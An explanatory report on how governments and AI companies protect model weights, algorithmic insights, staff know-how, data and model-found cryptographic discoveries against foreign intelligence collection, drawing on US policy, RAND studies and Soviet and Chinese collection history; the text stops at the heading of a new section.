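# How governments protect AI capabilities, talent and data against foreign intelligence collection

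## Counterintelligence and why AI companies became targets

Governments secretly gather information about one another, which is called intelligence collection. An intelligence service recruits people, intercepts messages, breaks into computers or reads public material, usually to meet a collection requirement, an instruction telling it which information to obtain. Counterintelligence means finding out what foreign intelligence services are trying to obtain or do, and stopping, misleading or exploiting them. For most of the twentieth century, these services sought war plans, codes and weapons. They now also seek artificial intelligence, and private companies build most of it. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and codebreaking, said foreign services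 "are actively targeting" AI laboratories' "models, research, and people". American officials accuse China most often. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised in IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), also found a threat from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors.

The official US definition of counterintelligence covers countering sabotage, assassination and covert influence as well as espionage, whether the opponent is a state intelligence service, a foreign company or a terrorist group. The definition appears in the *National Counterintelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI also distinguishes offensive activities, such as deceiving or exploiting a foreign service, from defensive measures that protect people and organisations. Only agencies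 with the legal authority may carry out offensive activities, so a company's own counterintelligence staff can do only defensive work.

### One stolen file, four kinds of work

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company copies the file holding a finished model onto a portable drive and gives it to a contact who works for a foreign intelligence service. Security, law enforcement, counterintelligence and export control all apply to this case, and outsiders often confuse them.

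A company's security staff focus on protecting its files. They decide who may open them, encrypt them, log each access and block large transfers. They can do most of this without knowing who might steal the files, since the same controls stop a spy and a rival firm. Officials use the term "security" more loosely. In 2023 Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, defined AI security as protecting systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", and in the same remarks he also included foreign theft of AI, according to The CyberWire.

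Police and prosecutors care about the engineer, because they need a crime, a suspect and evidence that will persuade a jury. The nearest real case is that of Leon Ding, a former Google engineer whom a US jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith's 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, reports that Ding took over 2,000 pages of Google's confidential material on AI while quietly setting up his own business in China. Feith is at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

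Counterintelligence officers want to know who sent the contact, what his superiors asked for, and which other engineers he has approached. They may want to avoid an arrest, because it would reveal to the foreign service that somebody was watching. They might prefer to leave the engineer in place and follow the contact, or to persuade the engineer to hand over a subtly damaged file next time. One op-ed that the House Intelligence Committee (2025) circulated in support of its own reform bill called every high-profile arrest "a success following failure", because counterintelligence had already failed to deter the recruitment and, for a time, to detect it. That judgment is somewhat harsh on the investigators, and the committee was promoting its bill, but it does reflect how counterintelligence and law enforcement define success differently.

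Export control is a licensing system in which a government requires permission before certain goods or technologies can go to certain foreigners. The rule binds even the lawful owner, so a company that sends its own file to a paying customer abroad may break the law even though nothing was stolen. American rules can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

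In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export order to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company switched both models off for everyone. The government did not publish the order. By Anthropic's account, the concern was that users could get round the models' safety controls, which is a separate problem from theft. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) says the order was probably based on a 2018 statute that lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence, and treats the order's breadth as unprecedented. In *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner objected that the tool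 was "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it cut off allied governments when they were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence. An export order can keep a model from people who never meant to steal it, but it offers much less protection against an engineer who has already decided to break the law.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available when it is made. Building one takes computing power, data, algorithms, people, and a lot of money and electricity. The computing power comes from many thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres. Feith puts the electricity demand of a major AI campus at 300 megawatts to a gigawatt or more. The data is mostly text, code and images that the company collects and filters. Commissioned experts and other models produce a smaller amount.

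Training begins with a large network of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and the weights start out random. Computers give the network a stretch of text, and it predicts the next fragment, which is roughly a short word or part of a long one. The computers compare the prediction with the real text, calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the network predicts well and has learned grammar, facts and a working knowledge of programming. A second phase turns this predictor into a product people will pay for. The model answers questions and attempts tasks, people or other software score the results, and similar adjustments to the weights make good answers more likely.

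Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model without paying for the chips, data or failed experiments that went into it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so the example of the engineer is plausible. The algorithms, meaning the designs and training recipes, are partly in code and documents and partly in the heads of staff, who can take them to another employer. Another developer can also copy some of the model's abilities by training a new model on its answers, a practice called distillation.

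### Who does the protecting

According to Defence24, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has played the primary role in US counterintelligence, with authority both to investigate and to run operations. Because the FBI is also a police force, the argument over whether to arrest the engineer or watch the contact often takes place within the FBI itself. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) works abroad and has no police powers. Its particular contribution is to recruit people inside foreign intelligence services who can reveal what those services are after.

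The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, drafts the national counterintelligence strategy and coordinates the other agencies but cannot command them. The FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the armed services each keep their own counterintelligence branch, and the NCSC lacks the power to combine their work, according to a press report republished by ACISAA. In 2025 the House Intelligence Committee proposed replacing the NCSC with a stronger centre, and the FBI wrote to Congress to register its "strong opposition".

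Meanwhile, in July 2026 the acting intelligence chief announced a 30% cut to the staff of ODNI, the NCSC's parent office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). One source had told CNN that the NCSC would probably be among the units hardest hit, according to Straight Arrow News' *Trump's new intelligence chief starts purge of agency workforce*. In October the new director, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). He now oversees the country's counterintelligence strategy and leads its AI policy with a smaller staff.

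The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center specialises in protecting AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Nakasone announced it in September 2023, after an NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. The NSA says the centre's goal is to defend the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry and others. The idea is that an agency that spies on foreign hackers can tell companies what those hackers are looking for. Some of the centre's output is public and fairly technical, such as its May 2026 guidance on a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools (NSA, 2026).

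It is unclear where the centre will end up. The NSA originally placed it inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. In September 2026 the agency began reorganising itself into five "mission centers", one of them for AI, and the Collaboration Center's future was still unsettled when Matishak (2026) described the plan in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*. The NSA's influence over AI companies has still grown. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the agency's director the job of determining which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, note that government review of those models is voluntary.

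In Britain, domestic counterintelligence is the job of MI5, the security service, which investigates but leaves arrests to the police. Its National Protective Security Authority, created in 2023, advises businesses and universities on security. China's Ministry of State Security both collects intelligence abroad and hunts foreign spies at home, jobs that the United States and Britain assign to separate agencies. American witnesses describe the ministry as the chief danger to US laboratories, and it is also responsible for protecting Chinese ones.

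### From government laboratories to private companies

Feith told the committee that during the Cold War, and even after 2001, much of the most sensitive American technology was in government laboratories, military facilities, classified programmes and a fairly limited set of defence firms. Those firms, known as cleared contractors, accept secrecy as a condition of the work. The government vets their staff, inspects their premises and requires them to report suspicious approaches. An AI company that trains a model with investors' money and sells access to the public has accepted no such conditions for that model. It keeps secrets because they are worth money to it, and it has little commercial reason to spend more on protecting a secret than it would lose if the secret were stolen, even if the country would lose more. Its employees also travel, publish and change jobs, which Feith credits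 with driving American innovation, though he also complains about the exposure.

At a House hearing in July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that anyone at China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, told the same hearing that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported both remarks and added that the White House had told national security agencies to help safeguard American AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework of the kind it ordered for quantum computing. Both former officials may well be right, but they were giving their judgement and not presenting measurements. The *Times*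 investigation, which drew on court records and more than 20 interviews, is stronger evidence. It found that foreign spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively, and that the administration had disbanded a strike force that the Justice and Commerce Departments ran against technology theft.

A start-up can go from obscurity to strategic importance in six months, and Feith complains that Washington has no systematic way of noticing this. Officials tend to find out when the company wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion. He wants the government to offer such companies threat intelligence, a named contact and voluntary security assessments, with binding duties only for those that later accept classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. That order seems sensible, though it leaves companies free to decline the early help.

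The large companies have begun to build their own counterintelligence teams. Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026 up to mid-November, against 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Most of the salaries range from $200,000 to $500,000, and many of the people with relevant experience come from government. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies train on, hired 16. It still faced a scandal in November over a relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, an executive at another company. US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her, and according to press reports surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", Jensen Huang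 has told House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy, and Nvidia's board does not think that company secrets were compromised. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr wants Congress to find out whether other companies are in Nvidia's position, and argues in *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (2026) that both companies and the executive branch should strengthen their defences.

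Putting frontier AI under state control would not necessarily protect it from foreign spies. The obvious precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, which Soviet intelligence penetrated even though the US Army ran it. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and the army used compartmentalisation, which meant that each person saw only the information their work required. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had arrived with the British team, still gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently did the same. Fuchs confessed only in 1950, after American codebreakers had read wartime Soviet cables.

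State control does not guarantee protection against espionage, and a company with far looser rules should not expect to do better against a comparable effort. Soviet spies had penetrated the American nuclear project by the summer of 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949. The American monopoly therefore lasted longer than Feith claims when he says it ended as soon as spies penetrated the project. The Soviet Union spent much of those four years finding uranium and building reactors and factories, which stolen drawings could not supply. An intelligence service that steals a model's weights has less left to obtain, since it needs only enough of the right chips and the electricity to run them.

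## What AI development produces and how each asset can be lost

### Weights

The weight file is the closest thing an AI company has to a finished product. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to secure weights ahead of other assets. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which thieves avoid by stealing the weights. They also need the model's architecture, the structure of the network before training, but they may be able to work it out from the layout of the weights. They need computing power too, and RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. To run a one-terabyte model at a useful speed, they must fit the whole file into their chips' memory. That takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which a foreign intelligence service can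 obtain.

Copies of the weights file sit on the servers that train, test and run the model, often in data centres that a cloud company owns. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, because staff mostly need to send the model questions and see its answers. RAND therefore thinks a company can put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. But the servers must stay online because customers expect answers at any hour, so hackers can try to reach the file over the network. The administrators who maintain the machines can also try to copy it directly.

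RAND counted at least one known leak of a leading model, and arguably two. Neither required hacking. In 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had given it to approved researchers. In 2024, an employee of one of the French company Mistral's early customers leaked a Mistral model.

The size of a model's weights file is the defender's main advantage. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and the company stores each in a single byte, half the space used in the earlier example of the engineer's file. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can move it in about two hours and 13 minutes. If the company caps outgoing traffic from those servers at 100 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes ten days, which gives the security team more time to notice. The cap does not stop someone from copying the file inside the building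 and walking out with a drive.

A stolen model loses most of its commercial value once better or cheaper ones are on sale, which may take less than a year. Its value for doing harm lasts longer, because nobody can recall the stolen copy, and a model that can help someone break into a power company's network can still do so after a better model appears.

### Access to a running model

A foreign intelligence service can get much of what a model offers just by using it. Anyone with an account can send questions to the company's servers, and the company's business depends on selling access widely. Spies can open accounts under false names, buy access from a reseller or steal a customer's password, and they don't need their own chips to run the model. They lose access if the company closes the account, and the company may be able to read everything they asked, which is a security risk for them.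 They can still use the answers they have already collected, including for distillation.

Unreleased models are a more tempting target than released ones. Only staff and a few outside testers can use them, so a spy who took over one employee's account could use a model that nobody can buy access to.

### Algorithmic insights

A model's weights come from one training run, but a company can reuse its algorithmic insights in later runs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND (2026), defines these insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or other desirable features. The definition excludes weights, chips and raw datasets. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a company has built its own private version of it. The paper draws on published research and on consultations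 with 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025. It sorts insights into three categories by when a developer uses them.

Training insights improve a model before or during its main training run. The best known is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which processes the parts of a text in parallel rather than one step at a time, as older designs did. Others include cleaning the data better and using fewer bits per number in calculations to save memory.

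Post-training insights are ways to improve a model that has already learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores guide further training of the first. Low-rank adaptation makes training cheaper by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of corrections to them.

Deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more useful. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few fragments of text and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than having the large model write them one by one. Other insights are just ways to word a prompt, such as asking the model to think step by step.

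The categories overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, list step-by-step prompting under both post-training and deployment. The division is still useful for working out who could exploit a theft. Many training insights are of little use without a very large computing budget, but a small team can apply a post-training or deployment insight to a model it downloaded for free.

How easily an insight leaks depends on four properties:

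- **Complexity.** One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training system that runs to tens of thousands of lines.
- **Access.** A small research team can keep a technique to itself for a while. Many techniques are worthless until engineers across the company apply them, and a spy can approach any of those engineers.
- **Medium.** A hacker can take source code, and a camera can capture a slide. What an expert has never written down has to come out in conversation. The same training recipe may exist in all of these forms, so the authors decline to match particular protections to particular kinds of insight.
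- **Observability.** Rivals can partly infer a model's architecture from its speed, its outputs and its test results. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, was plain to everyone once such models were on sale. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

An insight is worth more to a thief if it works across many models, chips and tasks than if it suits a single system. Its value also depends on how long it gives an advantage, which can be weeks or years. The advantage can end because general progress makes the insight obsolete or because somebody else discovers it independently.

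A valuable research insight can take up very little space. Under an influential rule published in 2020, developers with growing computing budgets were to favour bigger models over more data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that model size and data should grow equally. That advice fits in a sentence of under 100 bytes, less than a ten-billionth the size of a terabyte file. An employee could pass it on over the phone, and no cap on outgoing traffic would catch it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the correction cut the computing needed by a factor of about 3.7 at the scale of notable 2023 models, assuming that developers had followed the older rule.

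Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw on cases like this to conclude that an insight's strategic value does not appear to correlate with how easily a company can defend it. Model weights are valuable, but their size helps a company defend them. Insights lack this "size defense". Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets each fragment of text draw on the others. Workshop participants said that an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The transformer was never much of a secret, however, because Google published it in 2017. The finding is also a judgement from examples, since the researchers did not score insights for value and difficulty of defense and then calculate a correlation. Even so, a company that guards only its largest files is exposed if it has even one compact, valuable insight.

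AI companies already treat their insights as secrets. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

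A month later, Anthropic's chief science officer voluntarily published a curve of the company's pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the second phase of training. Kaplan noted that laboratories rarely share such data. A rival can learn from the curve how fast Anthropic has improved, but not the methods it used.

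### How many months a stolen method is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that average rate, stealing a method that halves the computing needed for a given result saves a thief about eight months of progress, assuming the thief has nothing equivalent already and can make the method work.

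The rate is uncertain. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy halved more slowly, every 16 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and includes post-training. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

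Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They modelled capability as *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computing used in training, *k* is the gain from using more of it, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computing needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the computing needed fell by a factor of about six each year. The plausible range for this factor is wide, from one (no progress) to 50, largely because the three families gave such different values of *k*.

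The table converts each estimate into the time that a stolen halving would save.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly reduction in computing needed | Value of a stolen halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 8 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
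| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6 times | 4.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the most efficient algorithms | 9 times | 3.8 months |
| *The Closing Window* | Top of the published range | 60 times | 2 months |

Faster progress shortens the useful life of a stolen method and increases the disadvantage of falling behind. A developer whose methods are a year out of date needs three times the leader's computing at RAND's rate and six times at the newer one. A spy who can report from inside a laboratory every month is therefore worth much more than one who steals a single method. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If methods go out of date twice as quickly too, a secret that would have lasted eight months in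 2025 now lasts four.

The value of a stolen method also depends on how much computing the thief has. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and found that most saved less than half the computing. The move to the transformer and the correction about model size and data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 scale, measured logarithmically. Both save more as computing budgets grow. An older design needed about eight times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. These experiments used networks of at most 29 million weights, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. The results still suggest that a thief with few chips would gain much less from such a method than the company that invented it.

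The gains from stolen methods also overlap. The gains that the team measured separately multiply to a 21.7-fold saving, but the methods together produced only a 7.9-fold saving. A stolen method that saves half on its own may therefore save less for a country that already has good methods.

### Know-how in people's heads

Some of what a laboratory knows is never written down. Researchers learn to recognise a training run that is about to fail, and they remember which promising ideas their colleagues tried and abandoned. Headline figures rarely include the cost of learning such things. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A researcher who knows which experiments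 failed can save a new employer the expense of repeating them.

Everyone who works on the models has some of this knowledge, and access logs do not record what they remember. They take it with them when they change jobs, usually lawfully, and may disclose it to a friendly stranger who asks good questions at a conference. The knowledge loses value as their former laboratory develops newer methods. A new employer also needs chips, data and a capable team to use it, and one person rarely understands a whole system.

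### Training data and user data

Much training data is a poor target for theft because the company never had exclusive control of it. RAND notes that developers often copy it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. Data that the company created or commissioned, such as answers written by experts and records of which model outputs people preferred, is more valuable. Data engineers and the contractors who produce this material need access to it, so a spy can first target the contractors, whose security is weaker.

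RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes, which would take more than 100 days to copy out under the earlier cap of 100 gigabytes a day. But a few thousand expert answers would fit in an email attachment. These answers can stay useful for several generations of models, until models become too capable to benefit from them, though a thief would need a model to train on them.

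User data consists of the questions, files and account details that customers give the company. The company stores it in databases and logs, and some engineers, support staff and safety reviewers need to see parts of it. A foreign service can steal it by breaking into those systems, taking over a customer's account or recruiting someone with access. The service would learn what an official or engineer is working on. This information has little to do with building better AI, and the law treats it differently from the company's other assets. Searching it takes time but no special hardware. A customer's business plan may be out of date within a year, but an embarrassing medical question can remain useful for blackmail for decades.

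### Designs for chips and data centres

A company that designs an AI chip has to share the design with the manufacturer, and may have to share parts of it with suppliers of memory and design software. Engineers at any of these firms can copy files or take what they know to a new employer. Much of what Leon Ding took from Google described the company's own AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one machine.

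A chip design stays competitive for perhaps a few years. A stolen design is much harder to use than a stolen weight file, because the thief needs a factory that can make chips to the same precision, and very few companies run one. A state without such a factory can still use ideas from the design in the chips it can make, or search the design for flaws to exploit.

Data-centre designs spread even more widely, because builders, electricity companies, cooling suppliers and planning officials all see parts of them, and satellites can photograph the finished site. A rival with money, land and a power supply could copy the layout to build faster. A saboteur could also use plans of the power and cooling systems for as long as the building stands.

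### Discoveries made by models

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use on the internet. RAND's 2024 report lists weights, architecture, training data and infrastructure as assets, and its 2026 report adds techniques for improving AI, but neither includes discoveries like these. A cryptographic weakness does not improve AI systems, but an intelligence service might value it more than the model used to find it.

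Three days earlier, the NSA had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The same day, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible. The NSA also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information to read later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today could still expose messages people send today.

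Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Presumably, only a few researchers and officials know the details, which are also in whatever notes and model outputs they have kept. Foreign cryptographers learned from the announcement that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, and that the newer post-quantum standards, which the US government adopted to withstand future quantum computers, do not share them. That narrows the search for anyone trying to repeat the work. Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on possible attacks against a type of post-quantum encryption, after showing it to the government and outside cryptographers, so the company does not treat every cryptographic finding as a secret.

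The secret keeps its value until the owners of vulnerable systems replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, but a June 2026 executive order gave federal agencies until 2035. A thief would need the mathematical method, traffic or a system to attack, and an undisclosed amount of computing power to use the discovery. A thief could also steal the model and have it repeat the search. Both companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

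The NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and whether to demand the first look at significant findings. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, attributes this to two unnamed people, who also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the agency's request. According to the story, a clearance requirement could be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs. Clearances could reduce the number of people able to leak a discovery, but they would not stop a foreign laboratory with a comparable model from making it independently.

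## How foreign intelligence services choose and collect AI targets

Foreign intelligence services usually collect technology that others have chosen. When a ministry, an army or a state-backed company needs something it cannot easily make or buy, officials turn that need into a collection requirement and assign it to an intelligence service or to a proxy, such as a trade office or a paid freelancer. The material goes to the people who wanted it, and their judgment of its usefulness shapes later requirements. Companies and police mostly see only the collecting, so they have to infer who asked for the material and whether it helped. The Soviet Union is the main exception, because Western governments obtained its paperwork.

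### The Soviet shopping list

Vladimir Vetrov was an engineer and a colonel in the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, where he evaluated the technical material its officers collected. In 1981 he began working for French intelligence, which called him Farewell, and he supplied about 4,000 KGB documents. Gus Weiss, who worked on the American response as a member of President Reagan's National Security Council staff, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that the documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB's arm for collecting technology abroad. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense published a detailed account of the whole Soviet collection system, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, which credits information "obtained directly by the United States and Allied countries".

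The system centred on the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials), whose members included the ministers in charge of the weapons industries. Engineers in 12 industries asked for Western documents and equipment. The commission turned their requests into requirements, each with a priority and often a maximum price. It then divided the requirements among the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), at least four other Soviet agencies and the intelligence services of Eastern Europe. In one entry from the mid-1970s, the Ministry of the Radio Industry asked for technical documents, no older than 1974, on IBM's 370 computers. The commission assigned the job to the KGB, with IBM listed as the source. Most requirements named a company, and some named the person who had the material.

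In the late 1970s, the commission also reserved about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, a sum the Pentagon valued at $1.4 billion. It would spend over 50,000 rubles, or about $140,000, on documents describing the US space shuttle's control system.

Ministries had to report regularly on how well they were using what they received, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*. The commission compiled their evaluations into an annual report that counted the documents and equipment obtained, the requirements met and the rubles saved. It sent copies to the Communist Party leadership and to the agencies that had collected the material. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter, for example, were credited with saving five years of development and $55 million in research.

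These scores are valuable evidence, but the people who produced them had reasons to exaggerate. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to make their own role look more important, though it still considered the totals conservative. The Office was also using the figures to argue for tighter Western controls. Ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980, while a purchase fund of half a billion a year would have come to 2.5 billion. Collectors may not have spent it all, and the savings probably left out capital costs, so the two figures don't show whether the programme paid for itself.

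The scores do show what spies added to open collection. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents the Soviets acquired each year were unclassified, but the Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 90% of the acquisitions that users rated most significant. The Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which worked mainly through open and academic contacts, met about 20% of the requirements but supplied only about 5% of the most significant material. The GRU met two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB for several important ministries. The Pentagon attributed this partly to the GRU's scientific orientation and its clearer understanding of what users wanted. That advantage would probably matter at least as much for AI, since an officer who does not know the field may hear a valuable training method described and not recognise its value.

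Accounts of the programme's success rate differ. The Pentagon found that collectors fully or partly met about a third of requirements each year, whereas Weiss put Line X's record at two-thirds to three-quarters. Weiss's figure may be cumulative. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requirements every year, they would have met about 70% of any one year's list after three years (1 − (2/3)³).

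Knowing the list allowed the United States to do more than catch individual spies. In January 1982 Weiss proposed giving Line X altered versions of the products it was looking for. By his account, the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI then passed it faulty computer chips, flawed turbines and misleading aircraft designs, and the Soviets never detected the operation. Some caution is sensible because Weiss was judging his own idea. He also wrote that Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover" after Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and their sources. But the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described the VPK as still setting requirements for Western technology years later.

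### What the public record shows about China

No public source on China compares with Vetrov's documents, so researchers have pieced the Chinese system together from government plans, recruitment notices and official forms. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) starts with the AI development plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan called for recruiting leading AI experts worldwide, buying and investing in foreign companies, and opening research centres abroad. Ministries then issued their own plans, and recruiters, conference organisers and Chinese professional associations overseas took up the same priorities, typically citing the original directive.

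Hannas and Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged that AI knowledge reaches China mainly through legal routes, and that many transfers, possibly most, go unmonitored outside China. They also described much of the system as disorganised and duplicative, which makes it quite different from one in which a single commission assigns numbered tasks.

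China also has a large professional service for monitoring foreign science, with statutes dating from 1958. CSET puts its workforce at about 100,000, including collectors, analysts and field operatives, and says the service emphasises metrics and contact with its "customers". The service relies chiefly on open sources, so this figure is not a count of spies. The Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence", so someone with the word in their official title may do work closer to a librarian's.

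States also acquire expertise through talent programmes, which pay experts abroad to bring their skills or knowledge home. The best known is China's Thousand Talents Plan, founded in 2008. Hannas and Chang searched for its participants in AI-related fields and stopped after finding 100. Most came from the United States, and they were typically university professors. Some programmes let participants keep their jobs abroad while sending information to China. The sample shows that AI specialists joined the plan, but not how many, or whether any passed on information they had no right to share.

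The closest documented Chinese equivalent to the Soviet requirements is a system run by the Ministry of Science and Technology. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) reports that the ministry asks Chinese companies and research institutes to complete forms describing the foreign technology they need. More than 140 science diplomats in 52 countries then look for suitable partners, and the ministry publishes their suggestions in a monthly bulletin. Between 2015 and 2020 the bulletin listed 642 projects, of which 171 (27%) mentioned AI-related terms. Russia accounted for 112 projects and the United States for 77, so China's interest was not confined to its rivals.

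Fedasiuk and colleagues examined 30 of the companies, chosen at random, to find out whether the diplomats got results. Fourteen had formed a Chinese partnership or otherwise exposed their intellectual property, eight had not, and there was too little information to judge the other eight. The count of 14 is generous, because it includes a Norwegian company that a Chinese firm had bought five days before the diplomats filed their report and a British one whose former software developer took an e-commerce job in Shenzhen. Fedasiuk and colleagues present the list as evidence of what China wants, not of what it can obtain. The list stops in 2020, before frontier models became commercially valuable.

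Outsiders mostly have to infer how China's intelligence services fit into this system. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, calls the services "key players" in illicit technology transfer. According to the Hoover Institution, the Communist Party created a commission in 2023 to exercise unified leadership over science and technology. Public evidence does not establish that the commission passes requirements to the Ministry of State Security, though it would be natural for it to do so. Hannas and Chang found that outsiders normally cannot trace the collection of technology for a particular state project to the office that ordered it.

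ITIF goes further and assumes that any technology or expertise a Chinese entity receives will strengthen China militarily, because state policy promotes sharing between civilian and military organisations. That assumption is too broad to help anyone choose what to protect, since it would cover even the biodegradable coffee cup on the diplomats' list.

### Channels of collection

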